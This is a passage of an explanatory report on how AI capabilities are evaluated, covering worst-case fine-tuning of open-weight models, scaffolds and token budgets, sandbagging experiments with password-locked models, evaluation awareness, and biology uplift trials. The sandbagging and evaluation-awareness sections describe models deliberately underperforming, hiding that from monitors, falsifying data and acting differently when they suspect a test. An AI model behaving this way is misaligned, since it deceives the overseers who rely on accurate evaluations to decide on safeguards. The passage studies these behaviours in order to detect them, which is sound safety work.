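That limitation matters because more training improves most abilities at once, while giving a model a calculator improves little besides arithmetic. The estimate for InstructGPT, a method of training models to follow instructions, was more than 3,900 for following instructions, but the method brought no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues took their results from other papers and ran no experiments themselves. They had little confidence in any single estimate and did not know how much several improvements would achieve together.

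The argument for a safety margin rests as much on how little it costs to improve an existing model as on how large the improvement is. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but many could afford to improve one they already had access to.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model by training it further. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mainly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker would modify the released version.

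The researchers trained the model to comply with dangerous requests, and then to do as well as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computation who could not build such a model from scratch. They compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese developers and with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold in both areas.

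In biology the extra training made a large difference, partly because it stopped the model from refusing. On one set of questions the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the modified model scored higher than the experts. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Compared with o3, it scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it was about level with o3 and roughly three to five points ahead of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with web access.

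Hacking scores hardly changed. The modified model did slightly better on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error, and o3 still scored higher. Wallace and colleagues also tried a different kind of training and two ways of using repeated samples, but none added more than four points. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

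They also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts to have a 75% chance of solving a professional-level challenge at least once. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of the software might be able to try that many times, but hundreds of attempts on a live system would be hard to hide.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that the model did not reach High in either area even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The researchers judged that releasing the model would add only a little risk, and the finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

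This is better evidence than a refusal rate, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. It still does not show the true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple. They did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they underestimated what those models could do and probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

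They also warned about relying on comparisons with existing models, because small increases in risk from successive releases could add up to a large one. That baseline has risen a good deal since then. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and has since found a narrower gap. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a British and American government assessment, published in July 2026, of the Chinese model Kimi K3. It concludes that the ability to break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish is no longer confined to a few closed models. A developer that checked only whether its open model was more capable than existing ones could now release a model far more capable than gpt-oss.

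### Better scaffolds

METR's finding that further work on a well-trained model brings only small gains has held up fairly well for scaffolds in software tasks. Many people doubted it because Anthropic and OpenAI had put much more work into their programming products, Claude Code and Codex, than METR had into its own scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with those METR had measured in its usual set-ups.

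Neither product was clearly better. To see how much of the differences chance could explain, the researcher recalculated the horizons on many random resamplings of the results. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of them and Codex in only 14.5%. Raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its horizon.

The comparison may be a little unfair to the products, because they are designed for a person to check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, even though no user was present.

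Another comparison of programming scaffolds, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the share of tasks the same model solved differed by at most eight percentage points between scaffolds, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A test with a tight token limit could therefore make a wasteful scaffold look much worse than a test with a generous limit would.

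Results on more general tasks are less reassuring. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only about six. Among the Anthropic models, the strongest gained the most from a structured scaffold on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted before collecting the data that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

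The 28-point figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, which may account for some of its lower scores. Even so, a 14-point difference could move a model across a threshold.

Distinguishing poor elicitation from adequate elicitation makes these results easier to reconcile. Starace cites 2025 work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. METR's comparison started with a scaffold that already worked reasonably well for programming, but a tester who starts with a bad one may still gain about 30 percentage points.

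### Larger budgets

METR's finding no longer holds for hacking tasks, mainly because newer models benefit from more computation. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. AISI gave the models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and they solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose above 10 million tokens.

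An average attempt at that limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Many attackers could afford that, so a developer has little reason to assume that only a state could reach the extra capability. Testing is expensive mainly because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. It gave the illustrative example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Testers who stopped at 2 million would see the model fail nearly every time. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds a little over five points. If the trend continued, 100 million tokens would bring the success rate to about 35%.

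Longer tasks tend to need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the time horizon for hacking tasks, meaning the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Progress over the previous year also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

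The 14-hour estimate is rough because the tasks have become too easy. AISI had explained in May 2026 that it kept the 2.5-million limit for its published horizons, even though this understated what models could do, because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable but makes the published number a poor guide to how dangerous any one model is.

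AISI saw a similar pattern in a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI gave Anthropic's model up to 100 million tokens to work through a 32-step attack on a simulated company. The model completed 22 steps on average and was still making progress as it neared the limit. No model AISI tested finished this range with a budget below 30 million tokens.

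### Where more computation adds little

More computation does not help on every kind of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared its effect on seven benchmarks, using up to 12 models and five attempts at each task in each condition. They called a model's progress weak if its recent gains implied that a tenfold larger budget would add less than one percentage point. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens.

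On the other benchmarks they measured how much the models gained beyond the budgets that testers normally use:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Increase in budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
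| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

The two small gains in software have different explanations. Performance on SWE-Bench Pro had nearly levelled off. On TerminalBench, McFadyen and colleagues had increased the budget by less than half, and all six models were still improving at the limit. If the average gain had continued at the same pace, a tenfold increase would have added about nine points. So extra computation seems to do little for software partly because testers already allow a lot of it. AISI found that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%.

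On HealthBench, a computing budget 625 times larger made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that more computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit, and much less when the model has no way to tell during the test whether it is right.

That could make biology less sensitive to computation than hacking, but the evidence is limited. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues had the model answer multiple-choice biology questions many times and took its most common answer to each, which did not improve the score. This was only one method, tried on one model in 2025.

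Longer runs can make results worse. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models on general tasks and found that they sometimes failed with a large budget on problems they had solved with a smaller one. The accumulated record of earlier work in a run could interfere with their reasoning. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because each budget was tested in a fresh run. Testers who want to know the most a model can do should therefore try several budgets, not only the largest.

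### More attempts and early stopping

Testers can also let a model submit more than one answer. McFadyen and colleagues found that this raised scores by 6 to 17 points on all five benchmarks in the table. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9 without it.

The scoring was generous, since it counted a success if any of the model's answers was right, even if the model could not tell which one. That suits hacking better than laboratory advice, because attackers can check whether each attempt worked.

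When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed number of tokens among ten attempts instead of using them all in one, the chance of at least one success on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts than with one. Newer models generally gained less from being restarted. Testing with many short runs made sense for older models but may understate what newer ones can do.

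A high turn limit doesn't help if the model stops before reaching it. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) studied this in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, using two open-weight models on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks. Each run could last up to 2,000 turns, but when the models were free to stop, they ended more than 90% of their runs early.

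On 21 of the benchmark's tasks, MiMo-V2.6-Pro completed 32.4% of the possible steps when it was allowed to stop by itself, 53.3% when the researchers kept it working, and 67.0% with a scaffold they had designed for long runs. The underlying model and the turn limit were the same each time. The gain of 34.6 points came from work on the scaffold and is far larger than METR's eight points.

Claude Mythos Preview had already fully solved the 21 tasks, and the gains from continuing were smaller on the other 20. The gains also shrank as the runs went on. For the second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average gain per hundred turns fell from 1.57 steps early in the run to 0.04 after turn 500. MiMo's 67.0% was higher than the 58.6% that Kang and colleagues calculated for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns, so the difference is weak evidence of which model is more capable.

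Under METR's 2024 guidelines, many of these early stops would probably count as spurious failures. Early stopping may also have affected METR's comparison of programming scaffolds. METR thought Claude Code and Codex might have done moderately better with prompts that discouraged the models from giving up early.

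## Experiments with models that hide what they can do

Better scaffolds and larger budgets help a model that fails for ordinary reasons, such as giving up early, but they may do nothing for a model that is sandbagging, or failing on purpose. Repeating the test doesn't help either. Three hundred straight failures would normally put a model's success rate at about 1% or less, but that calculation assumes the model behaves the same way outside the test. A sandbagging model could fail every attempt and then do the task for a user.

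An AI developer could hide a model's abilities from outside testers, which *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' high emissions. A developer could also hide an ability by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer that tries to remove a dangerous skill from a model but only suppresses it. Sandbagging can also come from objectives the model learned in training, without anyone asking for it, which *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) calls "model-initiated" sandbagging.

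With an ordinary model, testers can't tell how well their elicitation worked. Researchers therefore use password-locked models, which underperform unless given a password. They measure a model's full ability with the password, then test how much of that ability an elicitation method can recover without the password.

Researchers usually score an elicitation method by the share of the hidden performance it recovers, (*E* − *H*) / (*F* − *H*), where *H* is the model's score while it hides the ability, *F* is its full score and *E* is its score after elicitation. If a model scores 25% without the password, 85% with it and 82% after elicitation, the method has recovered 57 of the 60 hidden percentage points, or 95%.

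### What a few good examples can unlock

Greenblatt and colleagues worked mainly with models of about seven billion parameters. They trained each one to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password.

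On tasks with long written answers, training on a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked model often still performed far below its full ability, no matter how many it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude. The same problem would arise for any skill where a model is better than the people writing the examples.

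Testers who can't write good answers may still be able to recognise them, so the researchers tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and explain mistakes, but it did worse in mathematics. The weak model that the locked model imitated was so bad at mathematics that there were hardly any correct answers to reward. A model that hid an ability completely would produce no correct answers for this kind of training to reward.

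### A harder kind of lock

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared several elicitation methods in *The Elicitation Game*, including prompting, fine-tuning and steering (altering a model's internal activity while it runs). Besides password-locked models, they built "circuit-broken" ones, which had extra training that disrupts their internal activity when the password is missing.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the findings of Hofstätter's team and retests some of the models. According to the paper, the team found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but steering could not. Only fine-tuning worked on coding tasks, and the team recommended it.

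Prompting failed when the model had to write a program that runs, which is closer to what a hacking test demands than answering multiple-choice questions. A tester who had tried prompting only on multiple-choice questions might therefore trust it too much.

### Ten models and one team of investigators

In those experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding something, but people who test a new model don't know whether it is. Taylor and colleagues at AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI set up a game to find out whether investigators could tell which models were hiding something.

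A team of three or four people built the models. Another team of the same size had to say which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. There were ten models, five in a practice game and five in the final, and each set contained two sandbaggers and three harmless models. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with its password than without it. In the final, the builders also gave some of the models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, so that strange behaviour alone would not identify a sandbagger.

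In the practice game, the investigators caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and accused none of the harmless models. The final was much harder. Its two sandbaggers were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and had learned to imitate a real model about a ninth of their size. Cedar imitated it on most tests, and Oak only on capture-the-flag exercises.

The investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours when they could also fine-tune the models on a few correct answers. The table shows their estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

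| Model | What it was | Estimate before fine-tuning | Estimate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on capture-the-flag only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

Under the rules, an estimate was correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a harmless model. The investigators got one model right before fine-tuning and two after it. Before fine-tuning, they wrote that Cedar was the only model they were confident should be deployed. They expected a model of Yew's apparent size to perform better, so they took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones.

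Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at least two right about 81% of the time. But one team and ten models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the investigators probably exaggerated some of their estimates because the rules rewarded confidence. Still, the result shows that a capable model can imitate a weaker one well enough to fool people who are looking for such imitation.

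The deception detectors did better than the transcripts. They gave a strong signal on Cedar, but Baobab's double negatives also triggered them. The investigators didn't trust the detectors enough to rely on them.

### Why training on good examples worked best

Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored Cedar's full performance on the tests where it had been sandbagging. The investigators ran out of time to try this on Oak during the game, so Taylor and colleagues did it afterwards, and Oak's capture-the-flag score rose by 35 points.

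Cedar had learned to give a weak model's answers to almost any prompt that lacked its password, but fine-tuning changes the weights that produce those answers. One example is far too little to teach a difficult skill from scratch, so a large jump in performance after training on it suggests that the model already had the ability.

A rise in score is only suggestive, though, and doesn't measure how much a model was hiding. A single example also raised Baobab's score on a set of difficult science questions by 10 points, although Baobab was harmless. Oak gained only 13 points from its password but 35 from fine-tuning, which is about 270% of its hidden gap.

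Taylor and colleagues concluded that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect, and advised developers to fine-tune on the task they are testing. Fine-tuning may be enough for a decision about dangerous capabilities, because the developer needs to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier low score. It would not be enough to establish whether the model had tried to deceive the developer.

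Fine-tuning a model on examples from one task doesn't always reveal what it can do on another. Fine-tuning Cedar on a science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points, but examples from other tests had almost no effect on Oak. Greenblatt's team had found that training on one subject usually unlocked the rest, but the Oak result shows that this can fail when a model sandbags selectively. Testers who have good examples only for harmless tasks therefore can't rely on them to reveal a dangerous skill.

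Training the models not to refuse didn't help. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests went down. The sandbaggers had been giving plausible wrong answers, not refusing. Some earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had recovered hidden ability this way, though often with training data much closer to the test questions.

Testers rely heavily on model variants with safeguards turned off, but neither using these variants nor counting refusals as successes rules out sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues suggest that poorly designed training against refusals could even cause sandbagging, if a model stops refusing openly and does worse work instead.

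### Recovering ability without retraining

Le and colleagues doubted that steering was as ineffective as *The Elicitation Game* had suggested. Their method compares a model's internal activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it hides an ability. Then, while the model runs, the method sets a small part of that activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly, without changing the weights.

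They tried this on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and it recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden gap. A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with its password. Fine-tuning did about as well, recovering 90% to 103%, while random changes to the models' activity recovered almost nothing.

The method needed only two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged answers. But the researchers used the password to get the honest answers, and a real tester would not have it. Without it, they recovered only about 28% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. So the 94% to 101% figure applies to testers who already have a few samples of the model's honest work, and getting those samples may be the hardest part.

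Most of the results also come from multiple-choice questions about school science. On programming tasks, the method recovered 92% to 105% of the gap in three models that specialise in code, but only 39% in a general-purpose model.

Steering failed on circuit-broken models. On the one Le and colleagues built, steering left the model slightly worse than before, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap. On a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter's team, steering seemed to recover 89% when the researchers looked only at which answer the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and they put the real recovery at 35%. A multiple-choice score can therefore make elicitation look successful when the model still can't give usable help.

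Niyigaba and colleagues found a different internal sign of sandbagging. When they instructed four models to answer questions wrongly, components whose activity normally varies together became less closely linked. Switching off the components that changed most restored more ability than switching off random ones.

Those models were sandbagging because their prompts told them to, which may limit how far the finding applies. Le's team found that a signal learned from prompted sandbagging recovered roughly nothing in models trained to sandbag, which suggests that a detector built around one cause of underperformance could miss another.

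### Whether real sandbagging would be harder to undo

Researchers made every model in these experiments underperform. Greenblatt's and Taylor's teams both warn that hidden abilities may be easier to draw out of such models than out of one that underperforms for reasons of its own. A password lock is a simple rule, whereas a naturally hidden ability could depend on context in much more complicated ways. In most of Greenblatt's experiments, the researchers had also trained the model to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to draw out.

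A model with its own aims might also adapt to the elicitation. It could perform well during training to avoid being changed and still underperform elsewhere, or it could withhold the good answers that reinforcement learning needs.

Some evidence suggests that shallowness is not the only reason the locks are easy to open. Greenblatt's team locked very small models from the start of training. Unlocking them took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that were locked after training, but it still worked.

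Le's team used rewards to train models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested a test, without a password. Their method still recovered 95% to 101% of the gap. But when they trained models to sandbag in freely written answers, the method failed in three of four usable runs. Together with the results on circuit-broken models, this shows that an ability can stay hidden from methods that recover it in ordinary password-locked models.

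Real sandbagging could also be easier to catch. A model without a built-in rule would have to work out when to fail and how to make the failure look natural, and current models do much of their reasoning in writing, where a monitor can read it. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5, without a password lock, sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that it could use for a long-term goal. Apollo found that goals in the model's instructions strongly influenced its deceptive behaviour, so the case is poor evidence of how often a model would sandbag in an ordinary test.

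Reading a model's reasoning may become a weaker defence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra mostly escaped notice when testers told it to underperform and hide that it was doing so, and OpenAI expects that the company could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. This is evidence that Astra can hide sandbagging when told to, but not that it sandbags unprompted.

Locked models are therefore more useful for identifying poor elicitation methods than for confirming good ones. If a method can't recover an ability hidden behind a simple password, testers have little reason to trust it on a new model. Success is weaker evidence that the method works, because the test is fairly easy.

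### When a model recognises a test

A model that underperforms only in tests has to be able to recognise them. *Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises, or suspects, that it is being tested. Developers usually measure it by having another AI model search the tested model's written reasoning for signs of it.

OpenAI did this with 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued the tasks with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original conversations, which were real work, so models sometimes suspect a test when there isn't one.

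OpenAI then checked whether this awareness could explain Astra's better behaviour. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, it had about 57% fewer. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but Astra might still have behaved better because it recognised tests without saying so.

Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated much more often in scenarios designed to elicit deception or sabotage. It did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5's rate at the high setting was 27.7%.

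In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo thought that low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence of Astra's real tendencies because it so often recognised the test. Apollo also had only three days for testing.

Anthropic reported the same trend in its own models, with Claude Sonnet 5 mentioning being tested significantly more often than earlier ones did. Its internal activity also seemed to differ between most tests and real use, which suggests that a model can register the difference without writing it down. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

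Counting written remarks will miss awareness of that kind. The problem is worse with Astra, which tends to write shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and has more control over what goes into it. In AISI's tests, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a later model mentioned tests less often, it might only be because it wrote less down.

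How much it matters that a model is aware of being tested depends on what the test is for. A test of behaviour is supposed to show what a model does when it believes its actions are real, so a model that knows it is being tested directly undermines the result. Such a model can also look worse than it is. AISI saw Astra attack outside targets during simulated hacking challenges, but the model often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this influenced its actions.

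Evaluation awareness casts much less doubt on a capability that a model has demonstrated. If a model breaks into a well-defended test system, it has the skill to do so whether or not it knew the system was a test. Evaluation awareness therefore does little to weaken OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. The finding that Astra had not reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement is more open to doubt, because Astra could have recognised those tests and held back.

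Even if a model recognises that it is being tested, awareness alone would not lower its score, and the model may try harder. To underperform deliberately, it would also need a reason to fail and a convincing way of doing it, and its score would have to stay low despite the testers' efforts to draw out its full ability. Testers can make this harder by fine-tuning the model on the task. They have no equivalent remedy in a test of behaviour, because training the model to behave well would change the tendency they are trying to measure.

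## Biology tests: question sets, stand-in experiments and trials with people

Biology testers have to use less realistic tasks than hacking testers, who can watch a model break into a practice network from start to finish. In biology tests, a model answers written questions, finds faults in harmless laboratory procedures or works through a simulated experiment. In the most demanding studies, people attempt real laboratory tasks with or without a model's help. Those trials most closely resemble the threat, but they take months and cost far more than a set of questions.

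OpenAI sets its High threshold at meaningful help to novices. A model can know a lot of biology and still not meet that threshold, because the novice has to ask the right questions, recognise bad advice and do the work by hand. The main dispute about biology testing is how much those obstacles matter.

### Written questions

The cheapest tests are sets of questions with known answers. A high score is harder to reach by luck when each question asks for all the true statements in a list instead of one right answer. A guesser has a 25% chance on a question with four options and one right answer, but someone who marks five statements true or false at random has only about a 3% chance of getting all five right.

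OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists several current question sets, including a test of knowledge about biological risks, select-all questions on virology problems, open-ended questions about protocols (the written instructions for an experiment) and a set called TroubleshootingBench.

Troubleshooting questions are about why an experiment failed, which a beginner would normally learn from a more experienced colleague. Models were already good at these questions by early 2025. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in the experts' own specialties.

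As with other proxy tasks, a model's true inability to answer such questions is more informative than a high score. Each question contains the facts needed to answer it, whereas a novice whose cells have died may not know which facts to mention to the model.

Some newer tests give the model less help of that kind. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that start from raw experimental data. OpenAI was concerned that earlier benchmarks, which used charts and images selected for scientific papers, might miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work.

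*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested a separate skill, deciding what to do next, using 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics work. Each AI agent saw only the records that existed when the laboratory made its decision. The researchers then compared the agent's choice with the laboratory's on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, each plus or minus about seven or eight percentage points. The other three models scored between 18% and 30%.

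The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. This elicitation gap depends on the user, since a specialist could supply such a hint and a novice probably couldn't. The scores may also slightly understate the agents' ability, because each agent had only one attempt per task and a sensible choice could lose marks if it differed from the laboratory's.

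### Harmless procedures and simulated laboratories

Written tests don't show whether a model's advice works, so OpenAI has also tried its models' suggestions on harmless experiments in real laboratories. One experiment used a common procedure for joining pieces of DNA. OpenAI chose it because everything happens in one tube at one temperature, the ingredients are controlled and success is easy to measure. Those are good reasons, but a procedure this simple leaves out much of what makes laboratory work difficult, such as keeping living cells healthy for weeks.

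Another experiment connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed experiments, robots carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next round. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a 40% reduction in the cost of producing a protein. A model's suggestions can therefore be useful when robots do the lab work. This is little evidence of how much a model would help a novice at an ordinary bench, but it suggests that manual skill may matter less for anyone with access to such machines.

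OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) describes three exploratory tests that go beyond question sets. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sets out their designs.

Bio-Probe tests how well a model predicts the results of experiments. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared publicly, so the answers are unlikely to be in the model's training data. The model is given the background and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI uses the test to explore whether a model could help researchers decide which ideas to pursue.

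Twenty-one results can give only a rough answer. If a model put the probability on the right side of 50% in 15 of them, its success rate would be 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 89%. Guessing by coin toss would do at least as well about 4% of the time. The 21 results also come from only seven academics, so the experiments may resemble one another, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

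EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can develop new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, such as estimating how stable a protein is. It scores the method's accuracy on data the model has not seen, and grades the novelty of the approach separately. OpenAI treats the two measures together as a proxy for scientific creativity, which it thinks could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate, though the test is only loosely linked to any particular threat.

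The third test comes from Sequitur Research and measures how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra can do alone. The model had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms and design checks on its own early findings, work that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It planned the experiment, operated instruments, handled samples, recovered from mistakes and interpreted data, with no guidance once a run had started.

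A simulation can reveal whether a model loses track of a long project, which short questions can't. But it contains only the mistakes and surprises that its designers thought to include. Sequitur's version assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so its results are better evidence of what a capable institution could automate than of what a lone novice could do. OpenAI had not yet decided what result would indicate a worrying degree of uplift, so even a high score could not have shown that the model had crossed a threshold.

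OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reads the system card as showing slightly lower scores on the tests for the High threshold and a small net gain on those for Critical. SecureBio's separate assessment, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), also found mixed changes and no distinct jump in ability.

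Mowshowitz worries that the model may have recognised the tests and held back, though this reflects a general concern about sandbagging more than these particular scores. He doubts that the model deserves the Critical rating, but he isn't confident. SecureBio's similar findings don't remove the worry, because a model that held back in one set of biology tests could do so in another.

OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get a version of the model without safeguards to suggest ideas for new biological threats. They used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker who has no specialist knowledge and is still looking for an idea. They concluded that, overall, the model "shows weakness" at this and struggles to combine known concepts into anything new.

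That is reassuring about the attacker they imitated, but minimal prompts are weak elicitation by design. An attacker with specialist training might get more.

### Trials that scored written work

The best-known early uplift trials asked for written plans or answers, which are quicker and safer to assess than laboratory work.

In January 2024 the research organisation RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. Small teams played attackers and spent up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks writing a plan. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The main comparison had a dozen teams, so it could have detected only a large effect.

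OpenAI published a larger study the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, by Patwardhan and colleagues. Its 100 participants, half biologists with doctorates and half students, answered questions using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

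Anthropic found a bigger effect in the trial that contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, with safeguards off, scored 63%. Each group had only eight to ten people, and each average had a margin of about 13 points either way.

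The ratio also depends heavily on how well the comparison group does. Because the internet group scored 25%, even a perfect score in the other group would have been only a fourfold improvement. If the internet group had scored 15%, the other group's 63% would have been about a fourfold improvement. A developer that sets its threshold as a multiple therefore needs to specify what the comparison group should be able to do unaided.

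In a more recent trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, giving some only the internet and others the internet and language models. Two sets required participants to write code or direct AI agents, one required short written answers, and the other five were multiple-choice.

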